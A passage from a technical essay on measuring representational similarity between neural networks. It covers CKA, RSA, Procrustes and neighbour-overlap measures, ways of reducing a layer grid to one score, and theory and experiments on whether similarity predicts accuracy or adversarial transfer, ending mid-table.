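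$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle a_i,b_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

The $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the principal components of the two layers, written as unit vectors with one entry per input, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are proportional to their variances. If all the variances were equal, CKA would be the mean squared canonical correlation, up to a factor that depends on the layers' widths. F and G have the same two principal components, so their CKA is below 1 only because F has 87 per cent of its variance in the first component and G has 98 per cent.

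Because of the weighting, CKA largely ignores directions with little variance, even when a later layer gives them large weights. It also responds to differences that carry no information. *Contravariance Theory* points out that unequal scaling and duplicated neurons can change the score. For example, if F had ten copies of u2 instead of one, its CKA with G would drop from 0.99 to 0.65, while both canonical correlations would stay at 1.

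Four inputs also make high CKA values easy to reach by chance. Reordering G's rows removes their correspondence to F's, and CKA averages 0.39 over all 24 possible orders. Four of the orders give more than 0.8, and two of these, the original order and its exact reverse, give 0.99. A random order therefore has a one in twelve chance of scoring at least 0.99, so such a score would be weak evidence of any relation between the networks.

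With enough inputs, CKA can be very good at recognising corresponding layers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer of another copy was the one in the same position. These are the shares of correct matches:

| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
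| Linear regression of one layer on the other | 45.4% |
| SVCCA (better of two versions) | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA (better of two versions) | 10.6% |

In the transformer networks tested, all layers were equally wide, and every measure found a fair share of the right layers. Differences in width may therefore explain part of the CCA family's difficulty. The test supports choosing CKA to locate layers, but all ten copies had the same design, and the test did not examine whether the score tracks accuracy.

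### Distances, rotations and neighbours

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare recordings of brain activity. For each network, the tester computes a similarity or distance for every pair of inputs, which gives 19,900 values for two hundred photographs. The tester then correlates the two networks' lists. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, the original version uses the Pearson correlation to compare the rows for each pair of inputs and the Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the values, to compare the two lists.

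The choice of inner step affects which changes leave the RSA score the same. Rotating the axes does not change Euclidean distances, but it can change the Pearson correlation between two rows, because that correlation subtracts each row's average over the neurons. With Euclidean distances and rank correlation, the toy case scores 0.95 rather than 1 because three pairs of inputs are equally far apart in F, while one of those pairs is closer than the other two in G. Rank correlation uses only the order of the distances, so a slight separation between groups of inputs and a wide one give the same score if the order is the same.

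The *orthogonal Procrustes distance* measures how far apart two representations remain after the best possible rotation or reflection:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F=\sqrt{\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|X^{\top}Y\|_*}$$

The last term is the sum of the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$. The minimisation requires layers of equal width, but the second form also works for unequal ones. A distance of zero means the layers are identical up to rotation. The distance depends on scale, so testers often divide each matrix by its norm first, which makes the maximum √2, or about 1.41. With this scaling, the distance in the toy case is 0.22. When two layers have the same principal components, as they do here, the Procrustes distance depends on standard deviations and CKA on variances, so differences in low-variance directions affect the Procrustes distance more than they affect CKA.

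*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* keeps only the information about which inputs lie close together. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) used it to compare language models with vision models. For each input $i$, the tester lists the $k$ closest other inputs in each network, $N_k^X(i)$ and $N_k^Y(i)$, and computes the average share that appears in both lists:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

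If an input's two lists of ten have five inputs in common, that input contributes 0.5. A variant in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues divides the five shared inputs by the 15 that appear in either list, which gives 0.33. The two versions are easy to confuse in published results.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the measure depends on which inputs are neighbours, not on how far apart they are. The overlap could stay the same even if a candidate moved all its sevens twice as far from its ones. The score also depends on $k$ and on the number of inputs, $n$. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that its expected value for unrelated representations is $k/(n-1)$. In the toy case with $k$ = 2, the overlap is 1, the maximum, but unrelated representations would score 0.67 on average.

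Large probe sets also make the score hard to interpret. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that alignment between language and vision models reached only 0.16, and leaves open whether that is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) gives the size of the original probe set as 1,024 items and $k$ as 10, so the chance level was about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is therefore clearly above chance, but most of the neighbours still differ. When *Back into Plato's Cave* extended the comparison to about a million items with $k$ fixed, the trend for better language models to align more closely with vision models became much weaker. Two overlap scores are comparable only if they use the same $k$ and probe sets of similar size.

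The table lists the invariances and the toy-case results. None of these measures depends on the order of the neurons. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues marks PWCCA as an exception, but reordering the neurons only reorders the terms of the sum that defines PWCCA's weights, which leaves the weights unchanged.

| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores overall scale | Ignores any invertible linear map | Toy case |
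|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-match correlation, no depth penalty | no | yes | no | 0.91 |
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the same directions pass the cut | 1.00 |
| PWCCA | no | yes | no | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0.99 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances and ranks | yes | yes | no | 0.95 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | yes | only after normalising | no | distance 0.22 |
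| Nearest-neighbour overlap, *k* = 2 | yes | yes | no | 1.00 |

### From a grid of layers to one number

Each of these measures compares two layers at a time. A reference with four hidden layers and a candidate with six give a grid of 24 scores, and the auditor needs a rule for combining them into one score for the candidate.

Averaging all the cells is the simplest rule, but it compares early layers with late ones, which usually do different work. As a result, a network can score below 1 against an identical copy of itself. For example, if a network has three layers, with a similarity of 0.6 between neighbouring layers and 0.3 between the outer two, the average is 0.67. The average also depends on which components count as layers. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, computed CKA grids for 20 pretrained image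 classifiers and included steps such as dropout and the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The more of these steps the software lists separately for a design, the more weight they have in the average.

The auditor could instead compare only corresponding layers, which is straightforward when both networks have the same design. Kornblith and colleagues found that the layers added in deeper versions of a network effectively sit between the old ones, so relative position is probably a better guide than layer number when the networks differ in depth. The auditor could also compare only the last hidden layers, the default in *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024). The last hidden layer is closest to the output, but comparing it alone ignores all differences in earlier layers.

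Many researchers report the best-matching pair of layers. This avoids having to decide which layers correspond, but it may describe a part of the network that says little about its quality. In Klause and Bunzel's grids, similarity was highest in the earliest layers, which they attribute to simple features such as edges and textures that most image classifiers pick up. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of pairs searched. Gröger and colleagues show that for unrelated networks its expected value is at most

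$$\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of pairs, $\mu$ the average chance score, $\sigma$ a measure of its spread and $C$ a constant. Two networks with five layers each have 25 pairs, and two with fifty layers each have 2,500, which makes the allowance for luck about 1.6 times as large. A deep candidate can therefore get a higher maximum than a shallow one without being any more similar to the reference.

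Klause and Bunzel propose a compromise between these rules, the *Diagonal Box Similarity* (DBS). Their grids had the highest scores near the diagonal, where layers have similar relative positions. DBS averages only that region:

1. Draw a line from the first layers' corner of the grid to the last layers' corner. The Bresenham algorithm, a 1965 method for controlling plotters, picks the cells closest to the line.
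2. Around each of these cells, mark a box that extends $r$ cells in every direction, as far as the grid allows.
3. Average the absolute CKA scores of all marked cells, counting each cell once.

With $S_{ij}$ for the CKA between layer $i$ of one network and layer $j$ of the other, and $U$ for the set of marked cells, the score is

$$\mathrm{DBS}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{(i,j)\in U}|S_{ij}|$$

DBS allows for differences in depth because the line runs from corner to corner. The five-layer copy of a one-layer reference has a DBS of 1, whereas the depth penalty of Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues caps its score at 0.73.

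Klause and Bunzel tried 19 box sizes, from 1 to 300, and chose 5 after inspecting heatmaps of the results. At that size, networks from the same family, such as VGG or ResNet, stood out as similar. DBS scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.75, compared with 0.32 to 0.57 for their plain CKA score. The wider range makes networks easier to tell apart, but it is weak evidence that DBS is a better measure, because averages over fewer cells tend to vary more and the band leaves out many of the lowest scores.

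The choice between these rules can change which candidate scores as more similar to the reference. In the made-up grid below, the reference and two candidates, A and B, each have four hidden layers. Each cell gives the CKA for A, then for B.

| | Candidate layer 1 | Candidate layer 2 | Candidate layer 3 | Candidate layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference layer 1 | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.55 | 0.10 / 0.55 |
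| Reference layer 2 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.80 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.55 |
| Reference layer 3 | 0.40 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.80 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.55 |
| Reference layer 4 | 0.10 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.80 / 0.55 |

Candidate A resembles the reference layer by layer. Candidate B's first layer is nearly identical to the reference's, but the similarity is moderate and uniform everywhere else. With $r$ = 1, the DBS boxes cover every cell except the two corners that compare one network's first layer with the other's last.

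| Rule | A | B | Closer to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all pairs | 0.54 | 0.58 | B |
| Best pair | 0.80 | 0.95 | B |
| Corresponding layers | 0.80 | 0.65 | A |
| Last hidden layer | 0.80 | 0.55 | A |
| DBS, *r* = 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | A |

Someone who chose the rule after seeing the grid could make either candidate win. The auditor should therefore fix the rule, the measure and the probe set before running the comparison, and publish the whole grid along with the score.

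## What theory says similarity implies

Suppose the auditor has fixed the measure, the layers and the probe set in advance, and the candidate gets a high score. The most precise results about what this implies for accuracy concern *readouts*, linear formulas that turn a layer's activations into a prediction. If two layers are similar enough by the right measure, new readouts fitted separately to each will perform almost equally well.

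### Fitting a new readout to each layer

Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, compare layers by their usefulness for *ridge regression*, which is linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on the sum of the squared weights. Let $\varphi(x)$ and $\psi(x)$ be the activations of the reference and candidate layers for input $x$, centred and scaled so that their average squared length is 1. A task gives every input a target value $\eta(x)$. For each task, one fits the best ridge weights $\beta_\lambda$ on the reference layer and $\gamma_\lambda$ on the candidate layer, then measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. The GULP distance is the largest such gap over all tasks with a root-mean-square target of at most 1:

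$$d_\lambda(\varphi,\psi)=\sup_{\|\eta\|\le 1}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big(\beta_\lambda^{\top}\varphi(x)-\gamma_\lambda^{\top}\psi(x)\big)^2}$$

For example, the task might be to separate equal numbers of ones and sevens, with targets of −1 and 1. If a new readout on the reference layer has a root-mean-square error of 0.3 and the GULP distance is 0.1, a new readout on the candidate layer has an error of at most 0.4. A digit whose output has the wrong sign has a squared error of at least 1, so the candidate's readout gets at most 16 per cent of the digits wrong (0.4 squared). The same reasoning gives a limit of 9 per cent for the reference.

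The auditor can compute the distance without labels, because Boix-Adserà and colleagues also give a formula that uses only the covariances of the activations. The formula adds up the squared gaps over a full set of mutually uncorrelated tasks. The total is always at least as large as the gap on the worst task, so the guarantee still holds.

The guarantee applies to inputs from the same source as the probe set. If the two hundred photographs contain no barred sevens, it doesn't cover barred sevens. It also assumes that the auditor knows the covariances exactly. Boix-Adserà and colleagues limit the sampling error in the squared distance to a multiple of

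$$\frac{1}{\lambda^3}\sqrt{\frac{\log((k+m)/\delta)}{n}}$$

for layers of $k$ and $m$ neurons, $n$ inputs and a failure probability of $\delta$. With $\lambda$ = 0.01 the fraction in front is a million, so the limit is useless for two hundred photographs. In practice the estimates settle far sooner, and they found 10,000 images sufficient for a set of 37 pretrained image classifiers.

They used the same 37 classifiers to test whether the distance also tracks how much two networks' predictions differ on a single task. They gave 5,000 images random target values, fitted a ridge readout on each network and compared the predictions on other images. For every ridge penalty they tried, the GULP distance with that penalty ranked the pairs of networks by prediction gap better than CKA, CCA or PWCCA did. Because the targets were random, this test doesn't show which of the 37 networks classifies images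 best.

### Average tasks and the task that matters

CKA has a similar interpretation. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that linear CKA is the average agreement, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, between the best readouts on two layers when only the size of the readout weights is penalised. The average is over random tasks in which different inputs have uncorrelated targets. These tasks are very unlike digit recognition, because even two photographs of nearly identical sevens get unrelated targets.

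A candidate layer can fail completely on one task even when the average is high. Suppose the reference layer has two independent neurons with variances of 1 and 0.1, and the correct label depends only on the weaker one. The candidate layer contains only a copy of the stronger neuron. The two layers have a CKA of $1/\sqrt{1.01}$, or 0.995, yet no readout on the candidate layer can predict the label better than chance.

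The GULP distance detects this failure if the penalty is small. With $\lambda$ = 0.01 the distance is 0.90, close to the maximum possible gap of 1 on a single task. With $\lambda$ = 1 it is only 0.09, because the heavier penalty also keeps the reference's readout from using the weak neuron. The auditor therefore has to choose a penalty before knowing how strongly the reference's layer expresses the information that matters.

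Harvey and colleagues also show that if the Procrustes distance between two representations is small, the average gap between their readouts is small too. The Procrustes distance is the stricter measure, because it can be large even when the average gap is small, if the representations differ a little in many directions at once.

### The candidate's own output layer

None of this applies directly to the answers that the candidate gives. Its developer fitted its output layer during training, perhaps to faulty labels, and the similarity score does not use that layer. Let $r$ be the root-mean-square gap between the candidate's actual output and the output of a newly fitted readout on the same hidden layer. The triangle inequality then gives

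$$e_{\text{candidate}}\le e_{\text{reference}}+d_\lambda+r$$

where $e_{\text{candidate}}$ is the error of the candidate's actual output and $e_{\text{reference}}$ the error of a new readout on the reference. For the copy of the reference that swaps ones and sevens, $d_\lambda$ is zero, but $r$ is about 2, since its output is near −1 wherever the new readout gives 1. Estimating $r$ takes correct labels, because one needs them to fit the new readout. An auditor who has them can measure the candidate's accuracy directly.

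In *stitching*, the tester feeds the candidate's hidden activations through a small trained map into the reference's later layers, including its trained output layer, and measures how well the combination classifies. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, bound the extra error of this combination in terms of kernel alignment, which becomes CKA after centring. For stitching into the middle of a network, they assume that the later layers are Lipschitz, meaning that their output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input. The bound applies to a combination that uses the reference's final layers, not the candidate's, so the copy with swapped labels would pass this test too.

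*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves more generally that if each of two representations can be recovered from the other, they are equally useful for every task whose answer depends only on the input. The proof also assumes ideal output layers, which extract all the information available to them.

Their experiments suggest that the implication also holds outside the ideal case. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, never pairing a fully connected network with a convolutional one. As similarity approached its maximum, the probability that a stitched network kept more than 95 per cent of the receiving network's accuracy approached 1. Many pairs with low similarity also kept more than 95 per cent, because two networks can both represent what a task requires and differ in everything else they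 represent.

### The same answers from different activations

A low similarity score is weak evidence against a candidate model. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show that a network with one hidden layer and no non-linear function can solve a task perfectly with almost any arrangement of the inputs in its hidden layer. In one example, the hidden activations of a network that has learned a family tree of items form the outline of an elephant. The paper also shows that a network can generalise well, or resist random noise in its inputs, without arranging the inputs according to the task.

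Other conditions do restrict the arrangement. All solutions with the smallest possible weights give the same inner product for any given pair of inputs, so linear CKA between any two of these solutions is 1. Networks that must tolerate noise in their weights also have much less freedom in their arrangement. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which may be one reason real networks resemble each other more than they have to. Braun and colleagues checked their conclusions in simulations of non-linear networks, but the exact results hold only for linear ones.

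The freedom matters for attacks as well. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider a network that computes $w\cdot\varphi(x)$ and a second one with transformed activations $Q^{-1}\varphi(x)$ and output weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. The two transformations cancel:

$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\varphi(x))=w\cdot\varphi(x)$$

This holds for every input, including altered ones, so an adversarial example made on one network has exactly the same effect on the other.

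Two networks that compute the same function can still have a low similarity score. For example, if a hidden layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, multiplying one neuron's activations by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the network's answers unchanged. Attacks transfer perfectly between the original and the altered network, but the CKA between their hidden layers is 0.20.

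The result is different if the attacker perturbs the hidden activations instead of the image. When $Q$ is a random rotation of 100 neurons, a perturbation designed for the first network typically has about 8 per cent of its intended effect on the second, and is as likely to help it as to harm it. CKA would still be 1, because it ignores rotations. Someone trying to cheat the bank can only submit images, so the perfect transfer of image attacks is the relevant result for the digit reader.

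Gupta and colleagues looked for the same contrast in ten ResNet18 classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Each reached about 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They attacked one to seven networks at a time, searching for a single perturbation, applied to the images or to a hidden layer, that would make the networks classify 20 images of one class as another. Perturbations of the images worked on the remaining networks about as often as on the attacked ones, or slightly less often. Perturbations of hidden layers rarely transferred, although those in the first layer transferred more often than those in later layers. Transfer between these networks seems to depend on how the output responds to the input, which a comparison of hidden activations captures only in part.

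### Transfer to first order

For small perturbations, the dependence on the input can be written down exactly. Let $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ be the losses of the surrogate and the target on an image $x$ with a given label. An attacker who can inspect only the surrogate takes a step of length $\epsilon$ along its normalised gradient:

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla\ell_s(x)}{\|\nabla\ell_s(x)\|}$$

If $\epsilon$ is small enough for the target's loss to be nearly linear over the step, the loss rises by the inner product of the step and the target's own gradient:

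$$\ell_t(x+\delta)-\ell_t(x)\approx\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell_t(x)=\epsilon\,\|\nabla\ell_t(x)\|\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derive this formula in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and use its two factors to explain transfer. The length of the target's gradient measures how sensitive the target is to small changes in its input. The cosine, which they call gradient alignment, is the fraction of the largest possible loss increase that an attack designed for the surrogate achieves. With a step of 0.1, a target gradient of length 4 and a cosine of 0.25, that attack raises the target's loss by 0.1, while an attacker with access to the target could raise it by 0.4.

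For FGSM, the effect depends on whether the two gradients agree in sign, pixel by pixel:

$$\ell_t(x+\delta)-\ell_t(x)\approx\epsilon\sum_j\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial\ell_s}{\partial x_j}\Big)\frac{\partial\ell_t}{\partial x_j}$$

The greatest possible rise is now $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in the target's gradient. In both cases, the rise reaches its maximum when the target is the attacker's own surrogate.

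### Identical activations with different gradients

A similarity score on clean images does not determine the gradient's length or direction. Suppose the reference and the candidate are identical except for one neuron. In the reference it computes $f=x_1$, the brightness of a pixel in the middle of the image, and in the candidate it computes $g=x_1+10x_2$, where $x_2$ is the brightness of a pixel in the corner. If $x_2=0$ in every probe image, as can happen with handwritten digits because they rarely reach the corner, the two neurons have identical activations. Every similarity measure then gives its best possible value, and output agreement is 100 per cent.

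The gradient of $f$ is (1, 0) and that of $g$ is (1, 10), so the cosine between them is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10, and the gradient of $g$ is about ten times as long. The loss gradients have the same cosine and length ratio, because the loss depends on the image only through the network's output, and the two networks' outputs agree on the probe photographs. Suppose both networks answer "seven" when the neuron exceeds 0.5, and a photograph of a one has $x_1$ = 0.3. Brightening the corner pixel by 0.03 raises $g$ to 0.6 and changes the candidate's answer, while $f$ stays at 0.3.

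An attack made on the reference does much less damage. A step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient of $f$ changes $g$ by $\epsilon$, a tenth of the change from an equal step along $g$'s own gradient. If the auditor tested the candidate only with attacks made on the reference, the candidate would look as robust as the reference, and the auditor would miss the corner pixel.

The auditor could find this flaw by adding random noise to the probe photographs, which would vary the corner pixel. But the auditor can still miss a flaw that lies between the photographs, even if they vary in every direction. Let $f=x$ and $g=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ for a single input $x$ between 0 and 1. The two never differ by more than 0.01, and their correlation is above 0.999. Yet the slope of $f$ is 1 everywhere, while the slope of $g$ swings between −9 and 11. A function that oscillates this fast isn't smooth, and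 theorems about transfer require smoothness.

### Gradient alignment and smoothness

*TRS* (2021) proves limits on how often a targeted attack transfers, that is, an attack that tries to produce a particular wrong label. Its measure of smoothness is a number $\beta$: when an image moves by some distance, the loss gradient may change by at most $\beta$ times that distance. A small $\beta$ means a smooth network. The attack counts as transferred if both networks classify the clean image correctly and both give the attacker's label to the altered one. For a small enough $\epsilon$, the probability of this is at most

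$$\frac{\xi_s+\xi_t}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{(1+\bar S)/2}\Big)-\beta\epsilon^2}$$

where $\xi_s$ and $\xi_t$ are the average losses of the two networks on clean images, $B$ is an upper limit on the length of their gradients, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either network assigns to the attacker's label on a clean image. The cosine $\bar S$ is the highest one between the two gradients for any input and label.

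Some made-up numbers show how the terms compare. With average losses of 0.05, an $\ell_{\min}$ of 4, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 and $B$ = 10, the limits are:

| Highest cosine | $\beta$ = 10 | $\beta$ = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (orthogonal gradients) | 4.6% | 34% |
| 1 (parallel gradients) | 5.3% | no limit |

The direction of the gradients hardly affects this limit for smooth networks. If the networks are rough, the limit allows considerable transfer even when the gradients are orthogonal, because a gradient describes the loss only very close to an image.

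*TRS* also gives a lower bound on how often attacks transfer, which rises with the lowest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients. Two smooth networks with closely aligned gradients must therefore share many adversarial examples. Both bounds depend on extreme values over all possible inputs, which cannot be measured from a probe set.

The paper's experiments with ensembles, groups of networks that answer jointly, are consistent with the theory on smoothness. On handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, an ensemble trained only to have orthogonal gradients classified none of the images correctly under a strong iterated attack, while one also trained for smoothness classified 93.0 per cent correctly. These attacks had full access to the ensemble, so they test its robustness more directly than attacks transferred from outside it.

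Demontis and colleagues tested the first-order formula on transferred attacks. They trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten eights from nines, using separate training images for surrogates and targets. They trained two versions of each kind, one free to fit complicated patterns and one kept simpler by a penalty. When gradient alignment was higher, transferred attacks came closer to doing as much damage as attacks made on the target itself.

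The simpler versions had smaller gradients and withstood direct attacks better. They also tended to make better surrogates, since their loss changed less when they were trained on different images. However, gradient size indicated vulnerability only among classifiers of the same kind. The more complex version of logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. Demontis and colleagues treat gradient alignment as a relative measure because the damage from an attack also depends on how sensitive the target is.

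An auditor with the candidate's weights could compute both of these quantities directly from one gradient per photograph for each network, without running an attack. Each gradient needs a label, but the network's prediction can often serve as one. Comparing gradients would be more relevant to transferred attacks than comparing hidden activations.

### Shared strengths and shared weaknesses

Similarity to a reference network could predict either more or less robustness, depending on what similar networks share. Shared strengths would make a network more robust if it resembles a robust reference, but shared weaknesses would make it more vulnerable to transferred attacks if it resembles the attacker's surrogate, as Cox and Bunzel expect.

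Both ideas follow from the first-order formula once one assumes that likeness extends to the gradients. Let $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ be the losses of the candidate and the reference. For any perturbation $\delta$ of length $\epsilon$, the resulting rises in loss differ to first order by at most

$$|\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell_c-\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell_r|\le\epsilon\,\|\nabla\ell_c-\nabla\ell_r\|$$

A candidate whose gradients nearly equal the reference's is therefore about as robust to the same attack as the reference. If the attacker uses a third network as the surrogate and the reference resists the attack, the candidate should resist it too.

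When the reference is also the surrogate, the prediction for a similar candidate depends on how the reference performs under an attack designed for it. An ordinarily trained network usually performs badly under such an attack, so a similar candidate should perform badly too.

Adversarial training complicates the prediction, since a reference trained in this way may withstand even attacks on itself. Whether resemblance to it helps then depends on what exactly the candidate shares with it. The made-up candidates below face an attack with $\epsilon$ = 0.1 and the reference as the surrogate:

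| Candidate | Length of its gradient | Cosine with the reference | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the reference | 10 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Same direction, but more sensitive than the reference | 10 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Same direction and low sensitivity | 2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

When attacks are crafted on the reference, theory predicts by default that among equally sensitive candidates, those with gradients closer to the reference's are more vulnerable, because they share its weaknesses. Similarity protects a candidate only if the candidate is also less sensitive, by enough to outweigh the higher cosine between its gradients and the reference's. A similarity score on clean photographs can't distinguish the second candidate from the third, and the experiments with slightly robust surrogates show that this matters in practice.

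## Experiments that vary data, labels and width

Theory does not settle how much ordinary training makes accurate networks resemble each other, or whether inaccurate networks are any different. Researchers can test both by training networks and changing one thing at a time. Morcos and colleagues did this in 2018, and their experiments are still among the most direct evidence for the claim about accuracy.

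### True labels and random labels

Morcos and colleagues trained two groups of five networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs showing ten kinds of object. All the networks had the same eleven convolutional layers. One group learned from the correct labels and the other from randomly shuffled ones, so a photograph of a frog might be labelled a truck. All five networks in the second group used the same shuffled labels. Both groups reached a training loss near zero. The second group could only have memorised its images, because shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new photographs.

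Morcos and colleagues then compared the networks layer by layer on the training images, using one minus the projection-weighted canonical correlation as a distance. In the early layers, all pairs were about equally close. In the later hidden layers, generalising networks were clearly closer to each other than memorising networks were, though still far from identical. A memorising network was as far from a generalising network as from another memorising one.

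This gives the proposal some support. If the reference generalises, a candidate that also generalises should score higher in the later layers than one that has memorised its training data. Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers could miss this difference, because that pair may well be in the early layers. The choice of measure also matters, since plain CCA and SVCCA showed the same broad pattern, but cosine and Euclidean distances, which don't allow for linear transformations, did not.

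The equal distances also limit the use of a single reference. If the reference had itself memorised its training data, good and bad candidates would get about the same score. Google's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?*, a summary of the work for general readers, suggests that there are many ways to memorise the training data and fewer ways to learn something that generalises. Memorising networks therefore have no common pattern for an auditor to look for.

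The contrast in this experiment is also extreme. A classifier trained on shuffled labels gets about one new photograph in ten right, so twenty labelled photographs would normally expose it. The auditor is more likely to need to distinguish a digit reader with 98 per cent accuracy from one with 93 per cent, and the experiment did not test a difference that small.

### Networks of different widths

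In a second experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks at thirteen widths, from a quarter of the standard number of channels per layer to seven times the standard. The last convolutional layer had 128 channels in the narrowest networks and 3,584 in the widest. To keep the comparison fair, they randomly sampled 128 channels from this layer in each network.

After training, wider networks resembled each other more. The distance between two networks of the same width fell from about 0.47 in the narrowest group to about 0.28 in the widest. Before training, the distances were about 0.67 and 0.63, so most of the effect came from training. The wider networks were more accurate on test images, and the correlation between distance and test accuracy was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggested that the distance might predict test performance without a validation set.

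Width could account for nearly all of the −0.96 correlation. Both similarity and accuracy rose with width, so they would correlate strongly across the thirteen groups even if they were unrelated among networks of the same width. The result therefore doesn't show that, when two candidates are equally wide, the one more similar to the reference network is more accurate.

This experiment also measures the distance between networks that have the same design and training data and differ only in their random initialization. To use this distance, an auditor would need to train at least one more copy of the candidate on the customers' cheques. The developer could do this, but already has a test set for measuring accuracy directly.

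### Two hundred networks with different learning rates

Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of one design on CIFAR-10, varying the starting weights and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They then compared the eighth layer of every pair. The networks fell into five clusters, which corresponded to the learning rates, and one cluster was very unlike the other four. Yet all the networks reached a similar training loss, and many had similar test accuracy.

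The clusters seem to reflect real differences in how the networks work. In earlier research, Morcos and others deleted more and more channels from the same networks and measured how well the networks tolerated the loss. Grouping the networks by this tolerance and by their generalisation gave almost exactly the same five clusters.

A low similarity score could mislead the auditor. If the reference and the candidate came from different clusters, the candidate could score poorly because its developer had chosen a different learning rate, even if the two were equally accurate. The auditor could reduce this risk by checking whether the candidate resembles any of several accurate references trained with different settings.

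### Noise and the amount of training data

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, ask directly whether alignment predicts generalisation error. They begin with a model simple enough to solve on paper. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the correct answer is a fixed weighted sum of them plus noise:

$$y=w^*\cdot x+\varepsilon$$

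Two linear networks, each with one hidden layer, learn from separate sets of $n$ noisy examples. The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) is the variance of the weighted sum divided by the variance of the noise.

Their measure of alignment, *conditional copula entropy* (CCE), is based on neighbours. For each of $N$ test inputs, the tester finds the nearest other input in network A and looks up its rank in network B, where rank 1 is B's own nearest neighbour. If the networks are unrelated, these ranks spread evenly over the whole range. If the networks are aligned, most of the ranks are low. The tester sorts the ranks into $M\approx\sqrt N$ equal bins and computes

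$$\mathrm{CCE}(A\to B)\approx\sum_{i}p_i\log(M\,p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of ranks in bin $i$. With 10,000 inputs and 100 bins, an even spread gives 0. If all ranks fall evenly within the lowest quarter of the bins, the result is log 4, or about 1.4, and if they all fall in the first bin it is log 100, or about 4.6.

In the linear model, the CCE depends only on the correlation $\rho$ between the weights that the two networks have learned, and it rises as $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1. For large $n$ and $d$, with $\alpha=n/d$, Umar and Laio derive

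$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}\ \ (\alpha>1),\qquad \rho=\frac{\alpha\cdot\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\ \ (\alpha<1)$$

The first formula covers the *underparameterised* regime, where there are more examples than weights. In this regime, more examples or less noise make the two networks more similar. The second formula covers the *overparameterised* regime, where there are fewer examples than weights. Each network then learns only some of the directions in the input, and the two networks learn different ones, which explains the extra factor $\alpha$. The *interpolation threshold*, $\alpha=1$, lies between the two regimes. At this point a network has just enough weights to fit every example, including its noise, so the noise dominates the learned weights and $\rho$ falls to zero.

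The table shows alignment and error on new inputs, calculated with their formulas, for six cases that each have a noise variance of 1. The last column is the error divided by the variance of the correct answers, so a value of 1 means the model does no better than always predicting the average.

| $n/d$ | SNR | $\rho$ | Error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 2.01 | 1.01 |
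| 0.1 | 5 | 0.08 | 5.61 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.30 | 4.67 | 0.78 |
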